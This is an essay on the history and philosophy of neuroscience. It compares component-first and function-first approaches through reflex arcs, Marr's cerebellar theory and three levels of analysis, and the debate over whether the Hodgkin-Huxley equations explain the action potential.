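- Repeated discharges produce weaker and weaker responses.

These measurements show what a connection does, which Lewes rightly said a wiring diagram does not show. They are also the kind of indirect evidence that his stricter statements would have excluded.

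Lewes fared worse on inhibition. He had explained it as a conflict between excitations and saw no need for a special mechanism. Sherrington found that when a reflex bends a limb, the muscles that would straighten it relax, and he proposed that inhibition has a substance or state separate from that of excitation. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (1955), the psychologist Donald Hebb called the evidence for inhibition as a process in its own right decisive. But Lewes was right to distrust the many inhibitory centres that his contemporaries had proposed, because inhibition turned out to depend on particular synapses and cells throughout the nervous system.

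### Unjustified is not the same as false

The discovery of the arc did not refute Lewes, who had said only that the route was unproven. An explanation can be true even if the people who offer it lack enough evidence to justify it at the time. If someone names the right burglar on a hunch, the burglar's later confession shows that the accusation was true, but not that the accuser had good grounds for it.

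A well-supported explanation can also be false. Golgi had far better grounds for his network than the textbook writers had for their arc, yet the arc was closer to the truth. Lewes's own network was rejected along with Golgi's.

The textbook writers did have evidence for the part of the diagram that survived, because reflexes showed that some path had to run through the spinal cord. Most of what they had added for tidiness, such as fibres that never branch, did not survive, and no one found the cells that were supposed to turn sensations into ideas. The writers knew roughly what the lower arc had to achieve, but not what the higher arcs had to. This is only weak evidence for the function-first view, because the route through the spinal cord is also shorter and easier to trace.

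### The child and the candle

The Austrian anatomist Theodor Meynert had a more careful proposal about the higher arcs. The American psychologist William James explained it in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, with the example of a baby who sees a candle flame for the first time, reaches for it and burns its fingers (James, 1918). One reflex runs from the eye to the muscles that extend the arm. Another runs from the burnt finger to the muscles that pull the hand back. A baby with only these reflexes would reach for the flame every time.

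Meynert's scheme therefore adds a longer loop through the cerebral hemispheres, the two large halves of the brain. During the first burn, the sight of the flame, the feeling of reaching, the pain, and the feeling of pulling back each leave a trace there. Because they happened in quick succession, a path now joins their traces in that order. When the child next sees a candle, the arm starts to move as before, but the sight of the flame also arouses the first trace, which arouses the other three in turn. If the last one is strong enough, it triggers the withdrawal before the hand reaches the flame.

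James listed the assumptions behind this story:

1. The same brain process gives a perception when a sense organ arouses it, and an idea when other brain processes arouse it.
2. Processes that have occurred together or in succession tend to arouse one another again in the same order.
3. Excitation that reaches a lower centre tends to spread upwards and arouse an idea.
4. Every idea tends to produce a movement or to stop one.

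The second assumption is the old psychological law of association, with "processes" in place of "ideas". People had observed burnt children, and physiologists had observed animals without hemispheres, but nobody had seen a trace or a path between traces.

The scheme was nevertheless much better than hunger-cells, because it could be proved wrong. It implied that the lower centres are machines that respond only to present stimuli, and that the hemispheres have no tendencies of their own at birth. Early experiments on frogs seemed to support this. But the physiologist Schrader operated more carefully and kept his frogs alive longer, and some of them caught flies and buried themselves in the ground without any hemispheres. His pigeons flew to a table rather than a bar, even when the table was several metres farther away. In monkeys and humans the scheme failed in the opposite direction. Damage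 to the part of the hemispheres that controls movement caused real paralysis, so the lower centres could not be controlling all basic movement on their own. James concluded that he could no longer hold strictly to the scheme.

James then pointed out that the whole candle story could be redrawn inside the cortex, the outer layer of the hemispheres, by placing the tendency to reach there as well. He presented this as a way to keep the psychological truth of the scheme without its doubtful anatomy. If the story works equally well with its parts in either place, the child's behaviour is no evidence for one place over the other. James thought doubtful anatomy of this kind was widespread: "Too much anatomy has been found to order for theoretic purposes". People drew ideas as circles and associations as lines, heard that the brain has cells and fibres, and assumed that the brain was arranged like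 their diagram.

### Freud's Project and "brain mythology"

Sigmund Freud had worked under Meynert and studied nerve cells through a microscope. In the autumn of 1895 he drafted a far more ambitious scheme and sent it to his friend Wilhelm Fliess. The draft, known in English as the *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, first appeared in print in 1950, after Freud's death.

Freud began with anatomists' recent observation that neurons are separate cells in contact with one another. He imagined the rest. In his scheme, a quantity of excitation flows through the neurons, which tend to get rid of it, and barriers at the points of contact resist the flow. The barriers were meant to explain how the nervous system can keep lasting traces of the past and still stay fresh for new perceptions. He proposed that perception uses neurons whose barriers let excitation through and do not change, while memory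 uses neurons whose barriers resist it and become easier to cross with use. He added a third class of neurons for consciousness.

Freud knew that no one had observed these classes, and before the end of the year he told Fliess that he no longer understood the state of mind in which he had devised the scheme. Synapses do change in strength with use, as the Project proposed for the contacts between neurons. But Freud had no measurements of any contact, so this is another claim that was unjustified when he made it and later turned out to be roughly true.

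The German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers made the phrase "brain mythology" famous in his *General Psychopathology* of 1913. He wrote that people had rightly given this name to the anatomical constructions of Meynert and of Carl Wernicke, who studied disorders of language. The name also suits the Project's classes of neurons well, though Jaspers could not have had that unpublished work in mind. It is a little unfair to Meynert, because his scheme made claims about injured animals that Schrader could test and James could reject.

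### The conceptual nervous system

Skinner remarked in 1938 that C.N.S., the common abbreviation for "central nervous system", might as well stand for the Conceptual Nervous System. He was speaking first of reflex physiology. Physiologists inferred the "conductivity" of a synapse by comparing input with output, so Skinner considered it little more than the strength of a reflex assigned to a location.

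Skinner was harder on psychologists who used such terms to explain behaviour. Ivan Pavlov subtitled his book on conditioned reflexes an investigation of the cerebral cortex, but he reported only the behaviour of dogs and no direct observations of the cortex. The psychologist Edwin Holt quoted Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Holt then explained learning by "Pavlov's law", which Skinner thought was no better.

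Skinner later denied that his position had been anti-physiological, in a passage quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* page. He allowed that neurologists could discover facts about nerve tissue without any science of behaviour. But he argued that researchers must describe a neural fact and a behavioural fact quantitatively, and show that they correspond, before the first can account for the second. His argument is close to the evidential form of the function-first view, although he wanted a description of behaviour that did not mention what the behaviour is for.

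His best example is aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. A damaged area is easy to match with "he cannot speak" because those words describe the loss fairly completely. But "he speaks" describes almost nothing of normal speech, so a neural explanation has very little to match.

This is a strong argument, but Skinner undervalued the locations that physiologists had attached to their concepts. An experimenter who knows that a delay arises at the synapse, and not in the nerve or the muscle, knows where to put an electrode. Skinner also answered the argument that neural hypotheses suggest useful experiments by saying that they had led to more misdirected experiments and pointless theorising than progress, though he gave no count of either.

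Hebb compared the conceptual nervous system of 1930 to the gin of the same period, which was home-made and not very good. He said psychologists who thought they had given up neurology were still using an old version of it, and he wanted them to use a better one. Early studies had suggested that a nerve cell is inert until something excites it, and this had strengthened the belief that an animal is more or less inactive until hunger, pain or sex drives it.

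Around 1930 researchers learned that nerve cells can be active without outside stimulus. Hebb concluded that the brain motivates itself and that psychology could do without separate drives. Bexton, Heron and Scott then paid students 20 dollars a day to do nothing while seeing, hearing and touching very little. If thinking keeps itself going, the students should have been content. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy. Some asked 15 to 20 times in 30 hours to hear a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. The students also reported that they could not follow a connected train of thought, and they did worse on intelligence tests.

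Hebb changed his mind and turned to recent work on an arousal system in the brain stem, which excites wide areas of the cortex without carrying any specific message. If this system stops working, signals from the senses still reach the cortex but go no further. Hebb proposed that arousal is what psychologists had been calling drive, and that behaviour is most effective when arousal is moderate. This would help explain why people seek out puzzles and mild danger but may freeze when terrified. He called the account a working simplification and described his proposals as possible lines of research, not explanations.

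Lewes allowed a hypothesis to serve as a finger-post but not as a foundation. Hebb's stated defence meets that condition, and for the most part his practice did too. He gave up a neural theory when the students' behaviour contradicted it, and experiments on the brain stem supported the arousal system independently of the behaviour he wanted it to explain. He also pointed out that the claim about moderate arousal would remain useful as a claim about behaviour even with all the physiology removed.

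Hebb went too far when he said that drive had now acquired an anatomical identity. His reason was that arousal and drive both energise behaviour without steering it, but this loose resemblance falls well short of the quantitative match that Skinner required. Hebb had also just cited evidence that the arousal system might really be several systems. *The Cell Assembly* (Milner, 1957) describes a similar difficulty with Hebb's best-known construct, the cell assembly, which is a group of neurons that come to act together through repeated use. Hebb had tried to build it only from known or highly probable properties of neurons, but these soon proved inadequate and he had to add further assumptions. Milner kept the construct's role in psychology and proposed a revised version that made the neural processes more explicit.

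## David Marr: from a theory of the cerebellum to function first

Hebb proposed cell assemblies before anyone had observed one, but by the late 1960s theorists of the cerebellum knew their components much better. In 1967, John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai published a detailed account of how cells connect in the cerebellar cortex, the cerebellum's folded outer layer, and which cells excite or inhibit others. David Marr, then a research student at Cambridge, used their data, mostly from cats, to propose in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969) how this circuit could learn motor skills. The general idea that the cerebellum learns such skills came from the physiologist Giles Brindley.

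### A memory for movements

Marr gave each kind of cell and fibre a job:

| Part | What physiologists had observed | The job Marr proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Purkinje cell | Provides the only output of the cortex; inhibits the cells it reaches | Learns the situations that call for one small movement |
| Climbing fibre | Winds around the dendrites of one Purkinje cell and strongly excites it | Marks the moments when that movement is needed |
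| Mossy fibre | Excites granule cells | Carries information about the situation |
| Granule cell | Tiny and very numerous; its axon, called a parallel fibre, excites Purkinje cells | Makes similar situations easier to tell apart |
| Golgi cell | Inhibits granule cells | Keeps the number of active parallel fibres small |
| Basket and stellate cells | Inhibit Purkinje cells | Set how much excitation a Purkinje cell needs before it signals |

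Suppose a pianist is learning a short phrase. On Marr's theory, the learning goes like this:

1. The cerebral hemispheres (the cerebrum) command each small movement in turn.
2. Each command also reaches a cell in the inferior olive, a structure in the brain stem. That cell fires the climbing fibre of one Purkinje cell.
3. Meanwhile, mossy fibres carry information about the situation, such as the position of the hand after the previous note. Granule cells pass it on to the Purkinje cell.
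4. Every synapse between an active parallel fibre and that Purkinje cell becomes stronger.
5. After enough rehearsal, the situation alone makes the Purkinje cell signal. The signal brings about the next movement, which creates the situation for the one after it.

This works only if a Purkinje cell can distinguish similar situations. Marr suggested that a granule cell fires only when several of its mossy fibres are active at once. If two situations share a fraction *s* of their active mossy fibres, and a granule cell needs *R* active inputs, the situations share only about *s* to the power *R* of their active granule cells. With *R* = 4, an 80% overlap shrinks to 41%, and a 50% overlap to 6%.

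Marr also estimated how much one cell could store. A Purkinje cell in a cat has about 200,000 synapses with parallel fibres. He wanted at most 70% of them strengthened, because beyond that the cell would too often mistake a new situation for a learned one. If each situation strengthens *n* synapses at random, the share left unstrengthened after *x* situations is (1 − *n*/200,000) to the power *x*, which must be at least 0.3. The cell can then learn 480 situations if each uses 500 synapses, but only 47 if each uses 5,000. The theory therefore needs Golgi cells to keep the number of active fibres down.

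Most of the components in Marr's theory of the cerebellum were real, but he assumed some of the links between them. He treated the mossy fibres as randomly distributed to make the calculations possible, though he thought their real arrangement was not random. He also had to assume that the rest of the brain could turn a Purkinje cell's inhibitory signal into a command to move.

### The right synapse, the wrong direction

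Marr was unusually clear about which failed predictions would matter most. His essential prediction was that a parallel fibre's synapse with a Purkinje cell grows stronger if the fibre is active at about the same time as the climbing fibre. "If this is not true," he wrote, "the theory collapses." He also predicted that no other synapses in the cerebellum change with learning, and said that an error there would be embarrassing but not catastrophic.

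James Albus independently developed a similar theory in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (1971). Albus worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and started from the Perceptron, an early artificial network that learns to sort patterns into classes. The training procedure raises the weights of the active inputs when the Perceptron wrongly leaves a pattern out of a class, lowers them when it wrongly includes one, and leaves the weights unchanged when it is right. Albus argued that learning in the cerebellum would be stable only if it worked mainly by weakening synapses.

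Albus was right about the direction. In 1982, Ito and colleagues reported that these synapses weaken when parallel fibres and the climbing fibre are active together, an effect called long-term depression. Other researchers later found that the synapses strengthen when parallel fibres are active without the climbing fibre. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, combine the two results in one rule, which in simplified form is:

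change in strength = −*k* × (climbing-fibre rate − its usual rate) × parallel-fibre activity

Here *k* is a positive constant, and the climbing fibre's usual rate is about one firing per second. With *k* = 0.1 and parallel-fibre activity of 1, three climbing-fibre firings in a second lower the strength by 0.2, while a second without any raises it by 0.1. Kawato and colleagues show that this rule gradually reduces mistakes if the climbing fibre signals an error. In Marr's theory, the climbing fibre signalled the correct movement instead.

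Researchers once disagreed about whether these changes matter for learning, but Kawato and colleagues report a consensus that they are necessary for several kinds of motor learning. Much else is still in dispute:

- **What the climbing fibre signals.** Some researchers object that it either fires or does not, so it can convey little about the size of an error. Najafi and Medina (2013), in *Beyond "all-or-nothing" climbing fibers*, re-examine this objection and argue that Purkinje cells can represent the teaching signal in a graded way.
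- **Where learning takes place.** Many other synapses in the cerebellum also change, contrary to Marr's prediction. The ones he chose are still about 50 times as numerous as all the others put together.
- **What kind of learning it is.** Marr and Albus thought the cerebellum recognises patterns, while Ito thought it adjusts continuous control signals. Kawato and colleagues propose reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and punishment, and *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) develops another version of this idea.

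The Japanese encyclopedia entry *マーの小脳理論* ("Marr's theory of the cerebellum") concludes, in a fair assessment, that researchers have rejected or found little support for most of the theory's main elements. The exception is the general idea that the cerebellum learns movements under the guidance of a teaching signal.

### Why Marr was disappointed

Marr died in 1980, before Ito published these experiments, so they can't be why he changed his mind. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his posthumous book *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he still thought that something like his theory might be correct, but he was disappointed by how little it would explain even if it were.

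Marr tested his theory of the cerebellum by asking whether it would help someone program a mechanical arm. The theory suggested that a versatile arm would need a very large and fairly simple memory. It did not explain why the arm would need this memory or what the memory should contain, so even someone who knew all the theory's synaptic rules would not know how to move a hand to a cup.

Marr had the same complaint about vision. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists had found cells in the frog's eye that respond to small moving dark spots, and cells in the cat's brain that respond to edges. The physiologist Horace Barlow concluded that describing how single nerve cells respond to and influence one another is enough to understand how the nervous system functions. Marr had once shared the excitement about these findings. But by the 1970s the dramatic discoveries had stopped, and he doubted that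 more of them would help. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would show that such a cell exists, but not why it exists or how to build one.

Marr moved to the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, where people were trying to make computers see. They had found that even edges are hard to detect. An important edge often produces no clear change of brightness in the image, and texture produces many changes that are not edges. Physiologists had talked about edge detectors without noticing this difficulty, and Marr thought this was because people see so easily.

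### Three levels at the checkout

Marr concluded that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. Suppose a customer buys two items, for 37 and 48 pence.

The first level, which Marr called computational theory, is what the device does and why. The register adds, so the bill is 85 pence. It could have multiplied, for a bill of 1,776 pence, but people expect certain things of a bill:

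- Buying nothing as well makes no difference: 37 + 0 = 37.
- The order of the goods does not matter: 37 + 48 = 48 + 37.
- Nor does sorting them into piles, for instance if there is a third item at 15 pence: (37 + 48) + 15 = 37 + (48 + 15).
- Returning an item cancels its price: 37 + (−37) = 0.

Multiplication already fails the first of these, because 37 × 0 = 0.

The second level is how the device adds, which consists of how it represents the numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them. To add 37 and 48 in decimal notation, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8. In binary notation, the same numbers are 100101 and 110000, and different steps give the same total, written as 1010101.

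The third level is the physical form the procedure takes. A cash register can carry digits with transistors or gears, and a child can follow the same procedure with a pencil.

Marr's four rules don't quite define addition, though he said it was a mathematical theorem that they do. A register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the total would also obey all four rules, but it would charge about 54 pence for the two items. Adding a rule that any number of one-penny items costs that number of pence excludes this register and, for prices in whole pence, leaves only addition. Even a careful description of function can therefore fit more than one function.

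### Feathers and flight

Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, and wrote that "it just cannot be done." Aerodynamics explains why feathers and wings have the shapes they do. Similarly, he argued, anatomy and recordings can show how cells in the eye respond to light, but not why many of them respond to a bright spot with a dark surround. Explaining that requires knowing what a filter of this shape is useful for, such as finding changes of brightness at a particular scale.

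Marr's case for putting function first has roughly these steps:

1. What a perceptual system computes depends more on the problem it has to solve than on its hardware.
2. Many procedures can carry out the same computation, and many physical devices can carry out the same procedure.
3. Studies of neurons describe what the neurons do, but not what problem they help to solve or why their activity solves it.
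4. An explanation of perception has to include both.
5. Therefore, nobody can explain perception by studying neurons alone.
6. Therefore, researchers should work out the computation before they turn to the neurons.

Marr himself stated the sixth step near the end of *Vision* (1982). In an imaginary conversation with a critic, he advised researchers to make sure that their representations and procedures are sensible, robust and supported by experiments on perception before they "delve into the neurophysiology."

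The fifth step follows from the third and fourth and is hard to dispute, but the sixth doesn't follow from the fifth. If studying feathers alone can't explain flight, then understanding flight requires aerodynamics at some point, but not necessarily first. Palaeontologists treat lopsided fossil feathers as evidence that an extinct animal flew, though only because they know what such feathers do in living birds.

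The second step gives less support than it seems to. Many circuits can add, so we can't infer a device's circuit from the fact that it adds. But someone who knows the whole circuit can in principle work out its output for every input, and so discover that it adds. They may still not know its purpose, since the same adder could total prices or count votes.

In practice, working upwards from the circuit may be hopeless. Marr gave the example of trying to understand the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies, from the transistors of the computer that runs it. This difficulty is a good reason to look for the function early, but it does not show that an explanation someone did manage to build from the parts would deserve less trust.

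Marr's imaginary critic suggested that neurons may be unable to carry out the best solution to a problem and may use a "poor man's version" instead. Marr conceded that this was probably true of how people judge shape from shading, but he still thought that studying the ideal solution would help researchers find the cruder one. But if the hardware can determine which problem a brain actually solves, researchers may have to revise their description of the function after studying the neurons.

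### Marr's early theory as a test of his later view

Marr's theory of the cerebellum suggests that a mechanism can be trusted before its function is clear. In 1969, when scientists had not agreed on what the cerebellum computes, Marr predicted that one kind of synapse there would change under the control of one kind of fibre, and it does. Scientists still have not agreed on what the cerebellum computes. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (2026) reports that the theory of how the cerebellum learns has held up remarkably well in broad outline for more than 50 years, but that researchers still lack a concise answer to what the cerebellum does.

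This success was only partial. By Marr's own standard the theory failed, because the synapses weaken when he said they would strengthen. Predicting that a synapse changes is also less impressive now that so many others in the cerebellum have been found to change too. Marr deserves credit for the more specific prediction that the climbing fibre controls the change.

The anatomy suggested where to look, but the prediction of what would be found there also drew on ideas about learning. Marr already had Brindley's suggestion about motor skills. He had also worked out his scheme for separating similar patterns while looking for how the cerebrum might store information, and only later noticed that any network using the scheme would need something like granule cells. Albus got the direction right by asking what would make learning stable, which is a question about what the circuit has to achieve.

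The case therefore counts against a strict function-first view, because a vague idea of the function was enough to produce a testable prediction that partly succeeded. It fits the joint view better than the components-first view. But the success justifies trust only in a claim about one kind of synapse, not in Marr's larger picture, in which the cerebellum takes over whole movements. Ito saw the cerebellum as a side path that adjusts what other parts of the brain are already doing, and Kawato and colleagues agree with him about eye movements and simple conditioned responses.

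### Behaviour before circuits

Krakauer and colleagues revived Marr's argument in 2017, when new tools let neuroscientists switch chosen neurons on and off. They accept that such experiments can show that a circuit causes a behaviour, but deny that this amounts to understanding the behaviour. They call phrases such as "underlies", "mediates" and "is involved in", which papers often use to link a circuit to a behaviour, filler terms because they restate the causal result as if it explained something. The criticism is fair for many papers, though a causal result is still evidence that any later explanation has to fit.

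They also adapt the comparison with flight, arguing that researchers should first establish that birds fly, then that they fly by flapping their wings, and only then study the feathers. Someone who began with an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight. But when they quote Marr, they leave out the word "only" before "neurons". Without it, the sentence rules out learning anything about perception from neurons, which is more than Marr said.

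Their main example is the barn owl, but they also discuss the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field it produces. Researchers had mapped in great detail the circuit that keeps two fish from jamming each other's signals. They had usually tested fish with distortions that covered the whole body. Later work on how the fish catch prey showed that prey distort only a small patch of the field. When experimenters imitated these small distortions, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier tests had missed.

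The electric fish is strong evidence that researchers can overlook part of a mechanism if they have not studied how the animal uses it. It is weaker evidence that they must study function first, because the earlier account of jamming came before the work on prey and was not wrong.

Krakauer and colleagues also apply the argument to Marr's cerebellum. Experimenters often study motor learning by making a cursor move at an angle to the hand, so that people miss the target and have to adjust. Careful behavioural experiments showed that several processes contribute to the improvement, including deliberate strategies and learning from reward, although it can look like a single process of learning from errors, which the cerebellar circuit seems suited to. The mixture depends on the instructions and feedback people receive. Even a fully accurate description of the cerebellar circuit would not have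 revealed this, because part of the learning happens elsewhere.

In one published reply, Parada and Rossi reversed the question in their 2018 title, *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?* A psychology course page, *Levels of Analysis* (2024), pairs the reply with the article it answers and asks whether behavioural science needs the brain. The question is reasonable, because a behavioural description can group together processes that are separate in the brain. Krakauer still puts function first, and in the 2026 conversation with Rutt he supported this order with Sherrington's experiments on cats with severed spinal cords.

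### The case against starting with the computation

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, attacks the order that Marr recommended. Pillow grants that starting with the computation worked for locating sounds, but considers that an easy problem. He argues that for a hard one, such as recognising objects, it is difficult even to state usefully what the brain has to compute. Marr tried to do this by proposing that vision first finds edges and blobs, then builds a sketch of the visible surfaces and how they slope, and finally describes solid shapes. Pillow calls the edge-finding method, the blobs and the sketch dead ends in computer vision. Networks that learn from huge collections of images have overtaken them.

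Pillow also lists discoveries that came from data and that no computational theory had predicted. One is grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Another is replay, in which cells of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeat earlier sequences of activity. Pillow concludes that researchers may often understand the brain's procedures more easily by examining its hardware.

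The failure of Marr's programme for vision is a serious problem for his advice to start with function, since nobody followed it more carefully than he did. It shows that a description of function can be precise and still unhelpful. The success of trained networks is less damaging. Their builders had to specify a task and a measure of success, which is a crude description of function, and a network that recognises cats does not by itself explain how anyone recognises cats. The discovery of grid cells is also less damaging, since it concerns what cells do, and researchers still have to explain what the animal gains from them.

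Pillow also objects that brains do not separate the levels as neatly as digital computers do. If the connections in a network perform the computation, it makes little sense to study the procedure while ignoring them. Even the number of levels is a matter of choice. Marr's working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) had four, because it separated the mechanisms that carry out a procedure from the hardware.

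Some of Marr's admirers defend a weaker version of his advice. Edelman holds that a complete explanation needs every level, but that a clear hypothesis about the computation is especially important at the start of a project because it guides the rest of the work. A hypothesis can do this without being correct, as Brindley's suggestion did for Marr. Terrence Sejnowski (1991), in *David Marr*, credits later progress to models that used constraints from all three levels at once, which is close to the joint view that the philosopher Patricia Churchland defended.

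## The Hodgkin-Huxley equations and whether functional analysis explains by itself

Marr wanted researchers to work out what a system computes before studying its neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, one of the most successful theories in neuroscience, describe precisely how the membrane of a nerve fibre behaves, although Hodgkin and Huxley did not know which molecules were responsible. Philosophers still disagree about whether the equations explain that behaviour or only describe it.

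The theory is about the nerve impulse, or action potential, that a neuron sends along its axon. A resting axon has more sodium outside it and more potassium inside. When the voltage across the membrane passes a threshold, the membrane lets sodium in. This raises the voltage, which makes the membrane let in more sodium. A moment later the membrane lets potassium out, and the voltage falls back.

### The current through the membrane

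Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured these flows in the giant axon of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, combined them in one equation:

I = C dV/dt + Gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + Gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + Gₗ(V − Vₗ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Total current through one square centimetre of membrane |
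| V | How far the membrane's voltage is from its resting value |
| dV/dt | How fast V is changing with time, t |
| C | The membrane's capacity to store charge |
| Gₖ, Gₙₐ | The membrane's greatest possible conductance for potassium and for sodium, which is how easily each can cross |
| Gₗ | A small, constant conductance for chloride and other ions that leak across |
| Vₖ, Vₙₐ, Vₗ | The value of V at which each of these flows would stop |
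| n, m, h | Numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time, and that set how much of the conductance is available |

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. Each of the other terms is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, which is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which that term's current would stop.

Most of the work went into n, m and h. Each follows the same kind of rule, which for n is dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn. α sets how fast n rises towards 1, and β sets how fast it falls towards 0. Both depend only on the voltage at that moment.

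Hodgkin and Huxley found the powers and the rates with a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current this takes. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They stepped the voltage to a new value and held it there. The first term then drops out, because V is not changing, and α and β stay constant.
2. They separated the sodium current from the potassium current by comparing records in sea water with records in which choline replaced the sodium.
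3. They divided each current by its driving force to get the conductance at each moment.
4. They looked for a simple curve that matched the way the conductance rose and fell.
5. They repeated this at other voltages and found formulas that link α and β to voltage.

The potassium conductance rises slowly at first when the voltage steps up, but starts to fall at once when the voltage returns to rest. The fourth power of n reproduces both features, while n alone has no slow start. Suppose n rises from 0 towards 1 and covers 63% of the distance in one millisecond. After a quarter of a millisecond, n is 0.22 but n⁴ is only about 0.002. If n then falls from 1 to 0 at the same rate, n⁴ is down to 0.37 after a quarter of a millisecond. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the slow start better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

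The sodium conductance rises and then falls while the voltage is held constant. Hodgkin and Huxley described this with two variables in the expression m³h, where m rises quickly and h falls more slowly, so the product peaks and then declines. They could have used one variable with a more complicated equation, but two were easier to apply to the data.

Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations to calculate the impulse. They took all their constants from voltage-clamp records and adjusted none to fit the new results. The calculated impulse had about the right shape, height and speed. The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts from rest, compared with about 8 in the experiments.

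The equations also reproduced an odd effect, in which an axon fires when an experimenter switches off a current that has been holding its voltage away from the threshold. In the calculation, the holding current lowers n and raises h. When the current stops, little potassium can leave and a lot of sodium can enter, so the axon fires. But the calculated amount of potassium that crosses the membrane during an impulse was too high, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for that.

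### What Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had shown

The powers suggest a mechanism. Potassium might cross the membrane only at places where four charged particles are all in position. If n is the chance that a given particle is in position, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. Similarly, m³h could be the chance that three particles are letting sodium through and a fourth is not blocking it.

Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They wrote that very different equations would probably have done just as well. They had already given up one mechanism, in which a charged molecule carries sodium across the membrane. The movement of these carriers would have produced a large outward current before the inward one, but the experiments showed no sign of it.

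In the next paragraph, though, they said they considered it established that fairly simple changes in the membrane's permeability, of the kind they had measured, were "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena that the equations fitted.

*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* reports that none of Hodgkin and Huxley's papers mentions ion channels, the proteins through which sodium and potassium cross the cell membrane. The idea remained controversial for years. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) quotes the physiologist Bertil Hille's memories of meetings between 1965 and 1973, where prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed in 1976 that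 channels exist, and Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel in 1998.

The guess about particles turned out to be partly right. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, notes that a potassium channel has four subunits, which change shape as the channel opens. But they do not travel across the membrane, as Hodgkin and Huxley had supposed. The channel is a water-filled passage that twists open, and a ball of protein on a chain can plug its mouth. The match between the four subunits and the fourth power is striking, but Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen that power partly to keep the arithmetic manageable. Like the textbook reflex arc, their claim was partly true before anyone had good grounds for it.

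### Whether the equations explain the impulse

Craver argues that the equations alone do not explain the action potential. He says the equations for n, m and h give the time course of the conductances but not the reason for it, just as Ptolemy's circles predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they moved. For Craver, a good explanation lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, and gives them more ways to intervene. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops the impulse by blocking sodium channels. Setting Gₙₐ to zero in the equation also makes the impulse disappear, but the equation does not show that a poison could do this, or how.

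Hodgkin and Huxley knew that ions cross the membrane and that these flows change its voltage, and Craver counts this background knowledge as a partial explanation, or "sketch". His complaint is about the equations without any interpretation. That is a fair point about mathematics in general, since an equation alone does not show which quantity is the cause and which is the effect. But Hodgkin and Huxley did interpret their equation, and each term stood for a current that they had measured and could alter.

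Levy replies that Craver conflates two questions. The first is how a molecule changes the membrane's conductance, which the equations do not answer. The second is how large numbers of molecular events add up to a smooth impulse, which Levy thinks the equations answer well. On Levy's reading, the membrane contains many separate gates, each either open or closed. Each gate opens at random, with a probability that depends on the voltage but not on the other gates.

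The arithmetic shows why so little detail is needed. If n is 0.5, then n⁴ is 1/16, so a patch of membrane with 16 potassium gates would have one open on average, but the number would keep jumping between none and several. In a patch with 10,000 gates, about 625 would be open, usually between about 580 and 670. The total is nearly smooth even though each gate opens and closes erratically, and this is true whatever the gates are made of.

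Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated this picture in full. They did have some evidence for it. They had ruled out the carrier and found that warming the axon makes the conductance change faster without much affecting its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates but does not add new ones. In 1980 Sigworth and Neher recorded the current through single sodium channels. It went on and off in steps, and the sum of several hundred records resembled the current of a whole cell. Sigworth and Neher could do this without knowing the structure of a channel.

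Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also defends the model as causal and explanatory, and thinks its critics have misread the 1952 paper. Levy and Pence seem to be right that the model explains the impulse. Given the changes in conductance, the equations show why the voltage rises, why it falls and why the axon cannot fire again at once. Craver is right that the equations do not explain the changes in conductance, and Hodgkin and Huxley made both points themselves, one after the other.

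The case supports describing the whole precisely before working out the details of the parts. Physiologists had good reason to trust the account of the impulse about two decades before they could record from a single channel, and they could infer from it what a channel would have to do. But the case gives less support to leaving the parts out altogether, since sodium, potassium and the membrane are parts too, and Hodgkin and Huxley had measured them.

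### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

Psychologists seldom have equations this exact, but they often describe a system without identifying its physical parts. In a 1975 article, the philosopher Robert Cummins gave an influential account of how such descriptions explain. A functional analysis breaks a complicated capacity into simpler ones and shows how using them in the right order amounts to using the complicated one. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, gives the example of a child who can divide by copying numbers, multiplying, adding and so on.

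This goes further than a functional characterisation because it includes the steps the child takes, but it doesn't explain why the system has the structure it has. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* points out that Cummins mainly wanted to explain what a system can do.

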